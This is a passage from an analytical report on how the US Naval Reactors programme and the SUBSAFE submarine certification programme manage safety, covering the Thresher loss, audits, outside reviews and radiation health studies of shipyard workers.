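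The director personally chooses the engineers who work at headquarters. Three senior staff interview each applicant, and then the director does. Successful candidates commit to five years, including six months at a reactor engineering school at Bettis, and at the end the office invites the best to stay. The director also interviews every officer who applies to operate reactors in the fleet, and makes the final decision on each. Long careers matter because engineers who expect to answer for a design for decades have less reason to choose a solution that will last only until their next job.

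NASA describes two laboratories that check each other's work. The Navy began with two partly to guard against picking the wrong technology. In the early years Westinghouse developed a reactor cooled by pressurised water at Bettis, while General Electric developed one cooled by liquid metal at Knolls, in New York State. The first two nuclear submarines used one design each. USS Seawolf's liquid-metal plant ran for two years, but its steam generators leaked, and its sodium coolant reacts dangerously with water. The Navy replaced the plant with a water-cooled one in 1960. By 2003 separate companies still ran the two laboratories, but instead of competing, one led a new design while the other reviewed it and contributed ideas. The NNSA now describes both as parts of a single Naval Nuclear Laboratory, with nearly 8,000 staff, compared with about 5,500 in 2003. Closer ties may make the reviewing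 laboratory less willing to criticise the other's design.

The main contracts remove one common reason for hiding faults. They are cost-plus-fixed-fee, which means the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. There are no bonuses, so a laboratory earns nothing extra by finishing early, saving money or keeping quiet about a defect that would delay a ship. Because the laboratory doesn't profit from savings, Naval Reactors headquarters has to control the costs itself. Component suppliers usually have fixed-price contracts, under which cheaper work means more profit. Naval Reactors relies on inspectors from the Pentagon's contract-management agency to check critical suppliers. It picks the inspectors individually, and they take technical direction from Naval Reactors instead of their own agency's headquarters.

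### Small faults and other people's disasters

Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident to learn from, so it tries to learn from much smaller events and from disasters elsewhere.

Naval Reactors staff picture problems as a pyramid, with many minor faults at the base and a reactor accident at the peak. The bottom layer is deficiencies, the middle layer is near misses, which management usually reviews formally, and the top layer is incidents. After an incident, the ship's captain or the head of the facility must write a report that goes straight to the director, and headquarters is involved in every case. The report names the causes under four headings (procedures, material, personnel and design) and states how the ship or facility will prevent a repeat. Other parts of the programme also receive the report, and someone must then check that the remedy worked. By 1991 the nine reactors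 that the programme had run on land had produced 12,000 event reports, an average of more than 1,300 each. Congressional auditors read a sample of them, which dealt mostly with minor problems such as blown fuses and loose wires.

Future captains hear one lecturer talk about megacuries of radioactivity and the next talk about picocuries, which are 10¹⁸ times smaller. Both lectures teach that people who worry about tiny amounts of radioactivity will not have to deal with huge ones.

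The lesson is plausible for contamination, where a small leak and a large one can have the same cause, but less convincing for rare design errors. A reactor could have a dangerous flaw that causes no minor faults, such as a blown fuse or a loose wire, so nothing would appear in the reports until the reactor failed. Naval Reactors addresses these errors separately by calculating what would happen in unlikely worst cases, where the core produces too much power or receives too little cooling.

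Whether people report problems also depends on whether they expect to suffer for it. Soon after an event, managers gather those involved for a meeting that NASA describes as wholly about finding facts, not assigning blame. Yet the programme also holds individuals personally accountable for safety, and NASA does not explain how a sailor can know which principle will apply to him. The shipyard inspections partly address this. They happen every two years, with about twenty senior headquarters staff taking part, and the director presents the findings himself. A shipyard must assess its own weaknesses before headquarters arrives, and the inspectors mark it down for problems its assessment missed, so a manager is worse off for overlooking or concealing a fault than for reporting it.

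The best-known outside case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in the cold, and managers had overruled them. Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory has taught this case in a three-hour seminar that draws on Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. A materials expert explains how the joint failed and what decisions led to the launch. The laboratory's general manager then leads a discussion, whose main point is that managers have to seek out minority opinions.

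NASA's team and fifteen of its senior managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003, little more than three months after losing Columbia. By then more than 5,000 people in the naval programme had taken the course, about 35 per session. NASA admitted that it had no recurring training on system safety and safety-critical decisions for all its project managers and staff. A military organisation had spent some 15,000 hours of its people's time on a civilian accident that no enemy caused, alongside lessons on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and SL-1, an Army reactor that killed three men in Idaho in 1961. The attendance figures do not show that the seminar changed any decision at Naval Reactors.

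### A safety section without a veto

One of the 25 section heads is the director of reactor safety and analysis. He has no pump or valve programme to deliver, so he is relatively free of the pressure to trade safety against cost. His section analyses reactor safety, tracks problems at civilian reactors, and advises the other sections. When the author of a letter recognises that it affects safety, the safety section either joins the list of people who must concur or receives a copy for information. If the section objects and the author will not give way, the dispute goes to the admiral, like any other technical dispute.

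The two laboratories have a similar arrangement. Each has safety committees that are independent of the engineers doing the work and report to the general manager. The committees comment on proposals but cannot approve or reject them, and the general manager settles any disagreement.

Bowman wanted safety to be "mainstreamed", meaning that designers would build it in from the start and not wait for a separate office to add it. Naval Reactors therefore has no single document of safety criteria, and its safety rules are included in the technical requirements for each part of the plant. For example, naval designers use alarms only for conditions that need a response from the operator, and ships do not routinely run with uncorrected alarms. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began. A safety office reviewing a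 finished control room could ask for fewer alarms, but that would require a redesign.

The usual reason for not giving a safety office a veto is that it can weaken responsibility. If the office must approve everything, an engineer may rely on it to catch mistakes, and the office may assume that the engineer has already checked. NASA saw a related problem with giving vetoes to outsiders, since each one takes some authority, and with it some accountability, away from the project manager. The visitors also noted that people independent enough to judge a project freely often know too little about its current details. SUBSAFE handles the same problem differently, by dividing authority among three separate parties.

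The power to block a decision or stop work is widely spread at Naval Reactors, and the safety section has no special share of it. During design, any reviewer who refuses to concur can hold up a letter until the director decides. A field-office monitor in a shipyard can halt an unsafe operation on the spot. When a new reactor is being tested, a group representing the shipyard, the field office, the crew and the design laboratory must make its decisions unanimously, and each member can stop the work. The reactor may not start up for the first time until headquarters has examined the crew and the director has given his personal permission.

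Telling everyone that they are responsible for safety is not enough to produce this result, since NASA did so too and lost two shuttles. The difference may lie in the duties that Naval Reactors attaches to the principle: compulsory signatures, written dissents and the requirement that engineers live with their designs. It may also lie in the machines. NASA judged that naval reactors have large safety margins and give operators plenty of time to respond, whereas a fault on a shuttle could quickly lead to catastrophe. It is hard to know how much of the contrast is due to organisation.

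Embedding has weaknesses of its own. The safety section becomes involved when a letter's author notices that safety is at stake, so a hazard that nobody recognises may not reach it that way. The pink copy and the other reviewers are a safeguard, but the people doing the checking are the same ones doing the rest of the work. When a duty belongs to everyone, it can also end up with nobody clearly responsible for it. Naval Reactors has no post of systems engineer, the person who makes sure that the parts of a complex machine work together, because each section is supposed to manage its own connections with the others. NASA found that one of the three heads of fluid systems had in effect taken on that job informally for each design.

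### Shared training and a single director

Many signatures on a letter are worth less if the signatories all think alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that five reviewers each miss one dangerous flaw in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will miss a given flaw only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). But if one flaw in fifty is of a kind that their shared training didn't teach them to see, all five will miss about one flaw in fifty, and adding a sixth reviewer with the same training would make almost no difference.

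Naval Reactors is exposed to this problem because its engineers attend the same courses, often stay for their whole careers and all pass an interview with the same man. His criteria can be peculiar. In a story Yang retells, a candidate said he liked hiking, and Rickover told him to bring proof by the next morning that he had climbed nearby Goat Mountain. It turned out to be the mock mountain in a zoo's goat enclosure. The candidate jumped in, climbed it, had a tourist take his picture and got the job. Rickover was looking for initiative and may well have found it, but a staff chosen by one person is likely to share some of that person's blind spots. The lessons from Challenger and Three Mile Island partly correct for this because they come from mistakes made outside the programme.

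The more serious objection is that the programme depends on its director. In *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, Bowman (2003) called clear, centralised authority critical to the programme's success and said that all lines of decision pass through the director. The director is responsible both for safety and for delivering working propulsion plants to the fleet. NASA's hosts presented this as a protection, because Naval Reactors manages its own reactor projects and so no outside manager can press its engineers to cut corners to meet a schedule. But the pressure still reaches the director, who has to weigh delaying a ship against accepting a doubtful valve, and no one within the programme can overrule him if he judges badly. The secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can end his term only if they act together, and they would first have to learn of the mistake.

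The programme has changed directors seven times since Rickover left and has had no known reactor accident in that time, so it does not depend on one exceptional founder. But his successors are a narrow sample, because the order requires each of them to have experience in naval nuclear propulsion, which in practice means that the programme trained them. The arrangement has not been tested under a director who is careless, or who is confident and wrong about something important. The remaining protection would then have to come from outside the chain of command, chiefly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews new reactor designs, and from congressional auditors.

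## How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

In Naval Reactors, one director makes the final decision, whereas in SUBSAFE any of three separate officials can stop a submarine from going to sea. Many of SUBSAFE's rules exist because of faults that investigators found in USS Thresher.

### The loss of Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class of attack submarine. The U.S. Naval Institute gives its test depth as 1,300 feet, nearly twice that of other American submarines designed since the war. After nine months of repairs and modifications at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, Thresher made a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, with 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians aboard. A rescue ship, Skylark, kept in touch by underwater telephone. At 9.13 am the crew reported minor difficulties and said they were trying to blow the ballast tanks. Five minutes later the sea crushed the hull,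 killing everyone aboard.

The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room, leaving a hole two to five inches across. At test depth, seawater would come in at nearly 90 metres a second, so a two-inch hole would admit about six tonnes a minute and a five-inch hole about 40. In the official account, which Sullivan summarised for Congress, the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flow. Spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. The crew then released compressed air into the ballast tanks, but the air cooled as it expanded, and moisture in it froze and blocked the pipes.

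The court tested that last step by ordering a long ballast blow on Tinosa, a sister ship, at the pier. Ice formed on small strainers in the air pipes and choked the flow. There was also evidence that Thresher's crew would have been slow to stop a leak, as they had taken 20 minutes to isolate one in a flooding drill at the pier before the voyage. Leveson notes in her safety engineering textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that Thresher had no central position from which to close the seawater valves.

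Investigators suspected the silver-brazed joints, in which a melted silver alloy seals one pipe to the next. Thresher had about 3,000 of them exposed to sea pressure. During the overhaul, the yard tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 joints that it had not otherwise worked on and found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, roughly 420 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. If the yard picked the 145 at random, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from 270 to 610.

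The yard stopped testing after 145 joints to avoid delaying the boat further. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, the ultrasonic test was experimental and poorly understood, and a joint that failed it needed no repair if it passed a visual inspection and a test of the whole system. Senior officers also reasoned that any joint that had survived more than 40 trips to test depth, underwater explosion trials and a pressure test must be sound. This reasoning was weak because, by the rule of three, 40 safe dives are compatible with a risk of about 7 per cent on the next one, even if the joints don't deteriorate.

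Brazed joints had recently failed on submarines six times after passing pressure tests. Rickover was worried enough to have them replaced with welded joints throughout the reactor plant, so two parts of the Navy treated the same hazard very differently. The records were so poor that the court struggled to establish which of Thresher's joints the yard had pressure-tested.

### The case for an electrical failure first

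Bruce Rule analysed recordings from the Navy's secret sea-floor listening system in April 1963 and briefed the court on them. About fifty years later he gave a rival account in USSVI's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, a letter that reached members of the submarine veterans' association. In his timeline, Thresher's main electrical supply became unstable at 9.09 and failed at 9.11. The reactor's coolant pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. The hull stayed intact as the boat sank, then collapsed at 9.18 at about 2,400 feet.

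Rule argues that a burst pipe would have been impossible to miss. In a dry-dock test, the court had a jet of water at test-depth pressure aimed at electronic equipment, and recorded tremendous force, fog and noise. A crew facing that would be unlikely to have reported minor difficulties, and the noise would have made the telephone very hard to use. The listening system should also have picked up such noise, but did not. Rule overstates the jet's speed at 1,800 miles an hour, about nine times what the usual formula gives for a leak at that depth, but the dry-dock test still supports his point about noise.

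In his timeline, however, the first attempt to blow the ballast tanks began just before 9.10, more than a minute before the electrical supply failed. A crew with working engines would normally have driven the boat upwards, so something was probably wrong before the power failed. James Bryant, a retired submarine captain writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, suggests that smaller leaks and poor trimming had made Thresher about nine tonnes too heavy. If he is right, Thresher did leak, but far less than the court described.

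Outsiders can now examine the evidence because of Bryant's lawsuit. Before it, only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony were public. Since September 2020, the Navy has released more than 4,000 pages of documents. They show the crew was running the coolant pumps at fast speed, which needed the steam-driven generators. At slow speed, the pumps could have run from the battery, and the reactor might have stayed on. But the documents do not include the chart that Rule showed the court. In 2021 the Navy released a different chart, which comes from the same listening array but covers the wrong direction.

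Some testimony also supports flooding. *USS THRESHER LEST WE FORGET* (Schultz and Nodeen, 2013) collected the memories of people who had built up SUBSAFE. One of them, Zeb Alford, remembered hearing a tape on which Thresher's captain reported flooding in the engine room. But he was recalling it about half a century later, and Rule says that no message from the boat after the trouble began mentioned flooding.

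The U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020) says that the court could not determine the cause conclusively and that no evidence has since clarified it. A spokesperson nevertheless told The Independent that the Navy stands by the court's conclusions. Both accounts of the sinking include an electrical failure, a reactor shutdown and a ballast system that froze, but the large burst pipe is in doubt.

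### If the first diagnosis was partly wrong

SUBSAFE could have helped Thresher a good deal even if no pipe burst. The programme aims to help submarines recover from flooding as well as prevent it, and Thresher's ballast system failed in both accounts. After the loss, the Navy fitted submarines with an emergency system that sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter path with fewer restrictions. Bryant doubts the flooding account but thinks SUBSAFE could have prevented the sinking. The suspect joints were also dangerous, whether or not one of them sank Thresher.

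SUBSAFE does not cover reactors, so the reactor shutdown was addressed separately. The court recommended running the coolant pumps at slow speed on deep dives. The Navy also extended to all its nuclear submarines a procedure that uses the heat left in a reactor after shutdown to drive the boat for a few minutes, long enough to reach the surface. Naval Reactors had already allowed this on one missile submarine but not on Thresher, which dived deeper. Rickover had also agreed in 1961 to run Thresher's pumps at fast speed. The rival account therefore shifts some responsibility from the shipyard to Naval Reactors, the other programme this report examines.

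Any misdiagnosis of Thresher's loss did less harm than it might have, because the Navy corrected most of the serious weaknesses that investigators found, not only the one they thought most likely to have sunk the boat. A misdiagnosis does matter for judging SUBSAFE, because without Thresher there are only three clear flooding losses from before the programme to compare with its later record.

### What SUBSAFE covers and leaves out

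The Navy issued the certification rules in December 1963 and changed them 37 times before collecting them in a manual in 1974. The rules are meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance", which officials judge by asking whether the submarine meets each written requirement and whether someone can prove it. This assurance does not correspond to a probability. Leveson explains that SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts, because such estimates usually cannot be verified.

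The SUBSAFE boundary includes the pressure hull and its supports, anything that contains or is exposed to seawater, and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. Each class of submarine has books of diagrams that mark the boundary, so a pipefitter can look up whether a particular valve is inside it.

Besides fire, weapons and the reactor, SUBSAFE leaves out workers' health and mission success, though Sullivan called mission success a side benefit. NASA (2002), the first volume of the benchmarking study, lists who deals with some of the dangers SUBSAFE leaves out. A review board certifies weapons that contain explosives, and programme managers handle electric shock, battery explosions and similar hazards under a general military standard. The Navy wrote separate rules, modelled on SUBSAFE, for computer-controlled steering.

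SUBSAFE's scope is deliberately narrow. Its methods are slow and expensive, and Leveson thinks people accept them more readily because they apply only to what a submarine needs to surface and get home. The drawback is that someone has to decide correctly what the scope should include. On 21 May 2002 the research submarine Dolphin was on the surface in rough seas off San Diego when water came in through its only hatch, which was also the air inlet for its diesel engine. Flooding and fires drove all 43 people into the sea. Rescuers saved them, and the Navy later estimated the boat had been about two minutes from sinking.

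Sullivan writes in Schultz and Nodeen's collection that Dolphin had special features for draining water from the structure around the hatch. Over more than 35 years, people had lost sight of their importance, and modifications had weakened the boat's defences. The Navy redrew the SUBSAFE boundary afterwards to include the drainage features. This is a serious limitation in a programme that checks known requirements. The Navy had paid very close attention to hazards that involved no enemy, but only after someone had recognised the hazard and put it on a diagram.

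### Proof that the work was done

The four areas of certification (design, material, fabrication and testing) catch different faults. For example, a sound weld in the wrong alloy fails on material, while a weld made by an unqualified welder fails on fabrication even if the alloy is right. Leveson explains that the objective quality evidence in each area must rest on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. This evidence includes weld records, test forms and approved departures from the rules.

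The organisation that did the work keeps these records for the life of the submarine. The records let a later inspector work out who did what, which the Thresher court often could not do. They also give workers a reason to be careful, because each worker signs for a particular task. But a signature can be false, as the falsified steel tests that came to light decades later showed.

Re-entry control keeps a certificate up to date by requiring a record each time someone opens up a certified system. Before people disturb anything inside the boundary, they must open a record that identifies the job and the standard it has to meet. They can close the record only when the part is back in its certified condition and an independent person has reviewed the paperwork. During construction, this control begins once a component has passed its first inspection before testing.

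Parts also wear out when nobody works on them, so the Navy inspects critical equipment and structure at set intervals. Shipyards do some of these inspections and crews do others. A boat that misses one may lose permission to submerge unless headquarters grants a waiver. According to Leveson, the inspections began in 1969 so that USS Queenfish could operate for an extra year between overhauls. The extra time at sea may have made the inspections easier to accept.

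### One pipe joint, from purchase to sea trials

The places NASA's team visited in October 2002 included Portsmouth, the yard that overhauled Thresher. The yard's procedures at that time show how it would handle a single seawater pipe joint that needed replacing during a long overhaul.

Work on the joint starts with written instructions, and planners must finish those for the first sixty days of work before the submarine reaches the yard. The contract for the new pipe fitting includes the SUBSAFE requirements. When the fitting arrives, inspectors check the metal, in some cases with a full chemical analysis, and mark the fitting so that nobody confuses it with ordinary stock. Workers can look up the marking in a Navy database before the fitting goes into the boat, a last chance to catch an uncertified part.

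The yard then opens a re-entry record. The welder must have qualified in the exact procedure the job requires, and the measuring instruments must be in calibration. Inspectors examine the finished joint, perhaps by X-ray, and test the system under pressure. Everyone signs for their own part of the job. An independent reviewer checks that the documents are complete and the test results accurate, and the yard's quality assurance office signs last.

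If the joint falls slightly short of the standard, the programme manager cannot accept it alone, even if replacing it would delay the boat by a week. The yard has to ask the technical authority, although headquarters lets some yards decide on small departures within written limits. Under SUBSAFE, someone with the right authority would have to examine the risk and sign for it, whereas on Thresher a joint that failed the ultrasonic test could stay in place because it had passed the older tests.

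The yard audits its own work in stages, first the hull and its valves before the boat leaves dry dock, then the propulsion tests, and finally a selection of hull cuts and valves. The headquarters auditors come once at least 95 per cent of the re-entry records are complete. They check a broad sample and follow at least three critical components through all their records. Our pipe joint is unlikely to be one of those components, so its safety depends mainly on the people who made and checked it. The headquarters audit tests whether the yard's signatures are reliable in general. Only the yard and the fleet audit overhauls shorter than six months.

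Auditors write each fault on a card, and the yard must resolve the important ones before the fast cruise, in which the crew operates the boat as if it were at sea while it is still tied to the pier. Seven parties must agree before the fast cruise starts, including the ship, its squadron, the yard and the programme manager.

An admiral decides at a formal meeting whether to allow sea trials. According to Sullivan, the programme manager presents the certification file to the admiral and attests that the boat's condition is satisfactory. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office attend, and the admiral must confirm their agreement and discuss any dissent before signing. The submarine may operate without restrictions only after a second review, which follows the trials.

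### Three parties who can each say no

The three parties at that meeting have different jobs. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, and so has the strongest reason to hurry. The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow departures from them, and the manager can choose only among options the authority has approved. The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and checks that the other two comply. Any of the three can stop certification until the others have resolved the problem. Because all three must agree to approve, an unnecessary delay is more likely than a careless approval.

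People in the programme call the arrangement a three-legged stool. A story in Schultz and Nodeen's collection suggests how it can work under pressure. Robert Frick, who was responsible for certifying the new submarine Seawolf, recalled that the Secretary of the Navy had threatened to fire him and his boss because the commissioning might be late. At the certification meeting, nearly everyone told Frick that the boat was ready, but when he asked the safety office's representative, the representative ignored the others' stares and said no. This is Frick's own memory of a case that reflects well on him, and no public count shows how often the office objects or gives way.

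The three parties were also less separate than the image of a stool suggests. NASA's chart for new submarines shows the programme managers reporting to a senior civilian official of the Navy, and the safety office reporting through NAVSEA to the Navy's top admiral. But in late 2002 one admiral, Phil Davis, both oversaw the managers of new submarines and headed the directorate that contained the safety office. For submarines in overhaul, the programme manager, the safety office and the engineer who represented the technical authority all belonged to that directorate. Final authority over the technical requirements was in another part of NAVSEA, under Sullivan. That gave the engineers some protection, but a determined superior could still have put pressure on all three parties at once.

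### Audits by colleagues

Headquarters carries out two kinds of audit. A certification audit covers one submarine when construction or a major overhaul is nearly complete. A functional audit checks whether an organisation's procedures and habits are likely to produce safe work. Functional audits take place every two years at headquarters, in the shipyards and in the fleet. The headquarters audit lets people from the field examine the officials who normally audit them.

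Leveson describes the audits as cooperative, a point that Sullivan's testimony left open. A typical team has twenty to thirty members, and about 80 per cent of them come from other organisations that do SUBSAFE work, face the same problems and will soon be audited themselves. The auditors assume at the start that the organisation complies, and they must link each finding to a clear breach of a requirement or label it an "operational improvement". They discuss problems with the organisation as they find them, try to settle disputes before leaving, and expect its help in making the report accurate. The stated aim is to make submarines safer, and the audits do not rate individuals or assign blame. Auditors also take good ideas back to their own organisations.

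With this kind of cooperation, people who take turns auditing each other may go easy on each other, and an auditor who assumes compliance may be too quick to find it. The Navy limits these risks by requiring evidence for every task, sending some auditors from headquarters and giving the safety office the power to stop certification, so even a friendly audit can keep a submarine in port. Leveson thanks three SUBSAFE insiders for much of her information, so her chapter is better evidence of how the programme intends its audits to work than of how often they succeed.

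NASA's team watched part of a functional audit at the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut, and at Portsmouth it found a related practice that is easier to check. The yard held about 140 meetings a year, called critiques, to examine mistakes in non-nuclear work. Each began within a day or two of the mistake, with statements from the people involved. Under an agreement with the union, managers could not use the results to discipline a worker, but they could discipline someone who failed to report a mistake. Workers therefore knew that reporting a mistake was safer than hiding it. NASA did not explain whether this was also true at Naval Reactors.

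Audits and critiques can help only with the work they cover. Jess Schrum, who took over the SUBSAFE office in 1993, says in Schultz and Nodeen's collection that Electric Boat, a major contractor, had some of its SUBSAFE work contracted through different Navy offices specifically to escape oversight. In 1996, more than thirty years after Thresher sank, the Navy issued a list of the organisations authorised to do SUBSAFE work, which Schrum says was meant to prevent this.

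### The complacency of the 1980s

In 1984, after sixteen years without the Navy losing a submarine, NAVSEA ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE to see whether its discipline had lasted. In September 1985 it set up the safety and quality office as an independent organisation. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and a series of breakdowns in SUBSAFE components raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior specialists to review the submarine yards and other facilities. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

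Sullivan reported their conclusions to Congress with unusual frankness. Past success had made people complacent, and they had begun to treat standards as goals and become lax about tracking each submarine's configuration. Leveson adds that people had come to expect follow-up audits to find nothing new. Until 1986 auditors examined only individual ships, not the organisations that did the work. The functional audits, including those of headquarters, began that year, when the SUBSAFE manual was also revised. Those involved also concluded that the safety office needed equal standing with the programme managers and the technical authority.

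This episode supports the case for self-regulation to some extent. The Navy looked for decay in its own safety programme without a recent sinking to prompt it, found some, and gave its inspectors more power. The review began almost two years before the Challenger disaster, so that cannot have prompted it either. But the Navy had operated for years with standards that its own experts considered too lax, and nobody could have seen this from the number of submarines lost. The independent safety office and the audits of headquarters, which admirers now describe as central to SUBSAFE, were also introduced too late to explain the programme's safety record in its first 22 years.

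## What outside reviewers and exposed violations reveal

The Navy discovered the complacency of the 1980s through its own inspections, and outsiders know about it because an admiral chose to tell Congress. A programme that regulates itself and keeps part of its work secret could look safe only because nobody else can see its faults. We can test this by looking at what outsiders found when the Navy let them in, and at how long the violations we know of lasted before anyone noticed them.

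### Design reviews by invitation

Naval Reactors asks the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to review its designs, although neither has authority over Naval Reactors. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, found that outside agencies had reviewed the design of every prototype reactor (GAO 1991). The Navy uses these land-based reactors to test designs and train crews.

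Some of these reviews had consequences. When the NRC objected that one prototype might release too much radioactivity in an accident, Naval Reactors ordered modifications. A prototype in Idaho did not directly meet the rules on where reactors may be built. If 15 per cent of its fission products had escaped, people at the site boundary would have received more than the permitted dose. The NRC accepted the reactor anyway, because almost nobody lived just beyond the boundary and the emergency plans were good enough.

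The reviewers also visit the ships. Armijo (2012), the committee's chairman, thanked the director of Naval Reactors for two days of visits to the carrier Harry S. Truman and to the Virginia shipyard building the Gerald R. Ford, whose design the committee expected to review over the following year. Members spent two more days on a carrier at sea in April 2013, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2013) called "a once in a lifetime event" in its letter of thanks. These letters are good evidence that the reviewers had access, but they contain no judgement of the Ford's reactors, and they show that the reviewers were grateful to their hosts.

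Naval Reactors can ignore the NRC's advice. GAO reported that Naval Reactors had acted on "certain comments" from the NRC, which leaves open how many it rejected. The NRC also does not inspect the reactors' daily operation. The role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is narrowing too. Its 2026 guidance tells staff to screen possible topics for unique, novel or noteworthy issues, as a presidential order requires. A new type of naval reactor would probably pass that screen, but a change to an old one might not.

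### What Congress's auditors could open

GAO's own review went much further. A House subcommittee chairman requested it in 1989, after allegations that the Knolls laboratory had overexposed workers to radiation, designed unsafe reactors and mishandled asbestos and waste. The auditors worked from January 1990 to February 1991 and had full access to the programme's information. They also wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, offering to meet them at GAO's Albany office in the evenings or at weekends. Employees could therefore raise concerns without first discussing them with a superior.

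The auditors read more than 1,700 of the prototypes' 12,000 event reports, about one in seven. They chose those most likely to matter, including every report on certain safety systems, every report of a possible environmental risk, and every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors ranked as slightly more significant than the rest. They found no accident that damaged reactor fuel in 247 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that record rules out only accident rates above about one in 80 reactor-years. The minor reports are more informative, because people who write up small mistakes are probably not hiding many large ones. Typical reports described a student who removed the wrong fuses and shut down the reactor, and a worker who forgot one of his two radiation meters.

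GAO took its own measurements as well as reviewing paperwork. Its safety manager took 57 air samples and found no significant amount of asbestos in any. When a Knolls employee named a place he thought should carry a radiation warning, the auditors measured it with detectors borrowed from Knolls. They found some contamination, but far below the level that required a warning, because the laboratory had already cleaned the area. At the Bettis laboratory they found a radioactive spot smaller than a dime, which broke Bettis's own rule but no federal one. They also traced 78 shipments of radioactive or chemical waste from origin to removal and found no gaps in the records.

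The auditors concluded that the allegations of unsafe conditions had no basis. In testimony that April, GAO (1991) called Naval Reactors "a positive program in DOE", after many hearings about problems elsewhere in the Department of Energy. The praise is somewhat more credible because the same auditors had criticised the department's other sites.

They did find one serious lapse. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a Knolls prototype site worked in air containing more asbestos than federal limits allowed. A board from Naval Reactors blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Two former instructors had already complained of asbestos dust at another Knolls site, among 17 complaints about that site that GAO (1980) examined. After the 1986 lapse, Knolls modelled its asbestos controls on its radiation controls as far as it could. That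 a laboratory extremely careful with radiation had been careless with a familiar industrial hazard fits part of the critics' argument, that organisations notice the dangers they learn to look for in pursuing their mission, although the danger Knolls had learned to look for was an accidental one.

GAO's review was limited to laboratories and prototypes, not ships or shipyards, and relied on one nuclear engineer to assess the reactor designs. The auditors depended on written event reports, so they could have missed events that no one wrote up. The review is also 35 years old.

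### What stays secret

GAO also asked whether Naval Reactors used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Its auditors read thousands of classified documents and identified 11 that seemed not to need classification. The programme's classifiers agreed to declassify six and downgraded two more. One described a crane that had moved ten feet in a high wind, and another described an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. The auditors also found reports of chemical spills, asbestos problems and radioactive contamination that nobody had classified. This looks more like excessive caution than concealment, though the documents the auditors read were not a random sample.

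Secrecy can still hide faults unintentionally. The law restricts even unclassified information about naval propulsion plants, so an engineer with a technical concern cannot simply publish it and ask outside experts about it. GAO thought these restrictions had added to public mistrust, especially of Knolls.

Information on health and the environment is more open. The programme's own classification review, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, emphasises how much of this information is public. The programme still writes the yearly reports itself, and they continued with Naval Reactors' *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026).

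### The cancer studies at Portsmouth

Radiation injuries would be harder to keep secret, because death certificates exist whether or not the Navy publishes anything. In 1978 the physician Thomas Najarian and the statistician Theodore Colton used them to study Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repaired and refuelled nuclear submarines. They collected certificates for 1,722 former workers and asked the relatives of 592 whether the dead man had worked with radiation. In *The Lancet*, they reported six leukaemia deaths among the nuclear workers, where they expected about one, and almost 80 per cent more deaths from all cancers than expected.

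Najarian and Colton did not have the Navy's radiation records, so they relied on relatives to say who had done nuclear work, which can distort the result. In an invented example, 100 nuclear workers have died, 20 of them from cancer. If relatives report the nuclear work for 90 per cent of the cancer deaths but only 60 per cent of the others, the researchers will count 66 nuclear workers, 18 of whom died of cancer. Cancer will seem to account for 27 per cent of the deaths, when the true share is 20 per cent.

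Government researchers then repeated the study using the shipyard's employment and radiation records. In 1981 Robert Rinsky and colleagues studied about 24,500 men, some 7,600 of whom had measurable exposure, and found no excess of leukaemia or of cancer overall. According to Devanney's strongly opinionated essay *The red badge of cobalt 60*, Greenberg and colleagues (1985) later attributed the original result to biases in a very small sample.

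The Energy Department had meanwhile paid Johns Hopkins University about $10 million for a larger study of eight shipyards. *Nuclear shipyard worker study (1980–1988)* (Sponsler and Cameron, 2005) summarises the results. The researchers compared 27,872 workers with higher doses, 10,348 with lower doses and 32,510 with none. The higher-dose workers had a lower death rate than the unexposed ones, including from heart and lung disease. Yards choose fit people for demanding work, and fit people live longer, a bias known as the healthy-worker effect, so the lower death rate doesn't mean the radiation did them good.

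This study was only partly independent. Its funder, the Energy Department, is one of Naval Reactors' two parent departments. An advisory panel that had included Cameron reviewed the work twice a year. Sponsler and Cameron complained that no journal had published the detailed results 14 years after the study ended.

Researchers later expanded the group to 437,937 workers, including 153,930 who had worked with radiation. The radiation workers were 4 per cent less likely than the others to die of solid cancers, meaning cancers other than those of the blood. But the healthy-worker effect also biases this comparison. The effect is weaker when researchers compare radiation workers with one another by dose. When they did so, the risk rose by about 5 per cent for every 100 millisieverts, with a confidence interval of 1 to 8 per cent, although the differences between separate dose groups were not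 statistically significant. An international study of nuclear workers that includes Portsmouth also found that solid-cancer deaths rose with cumulative dose, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear worker data examined in new low-dose radiation health effects study* (2023). Its estimate was also about 5 per cent per 100 milligrays, which for gamma radiation equals 100 millisieverts.

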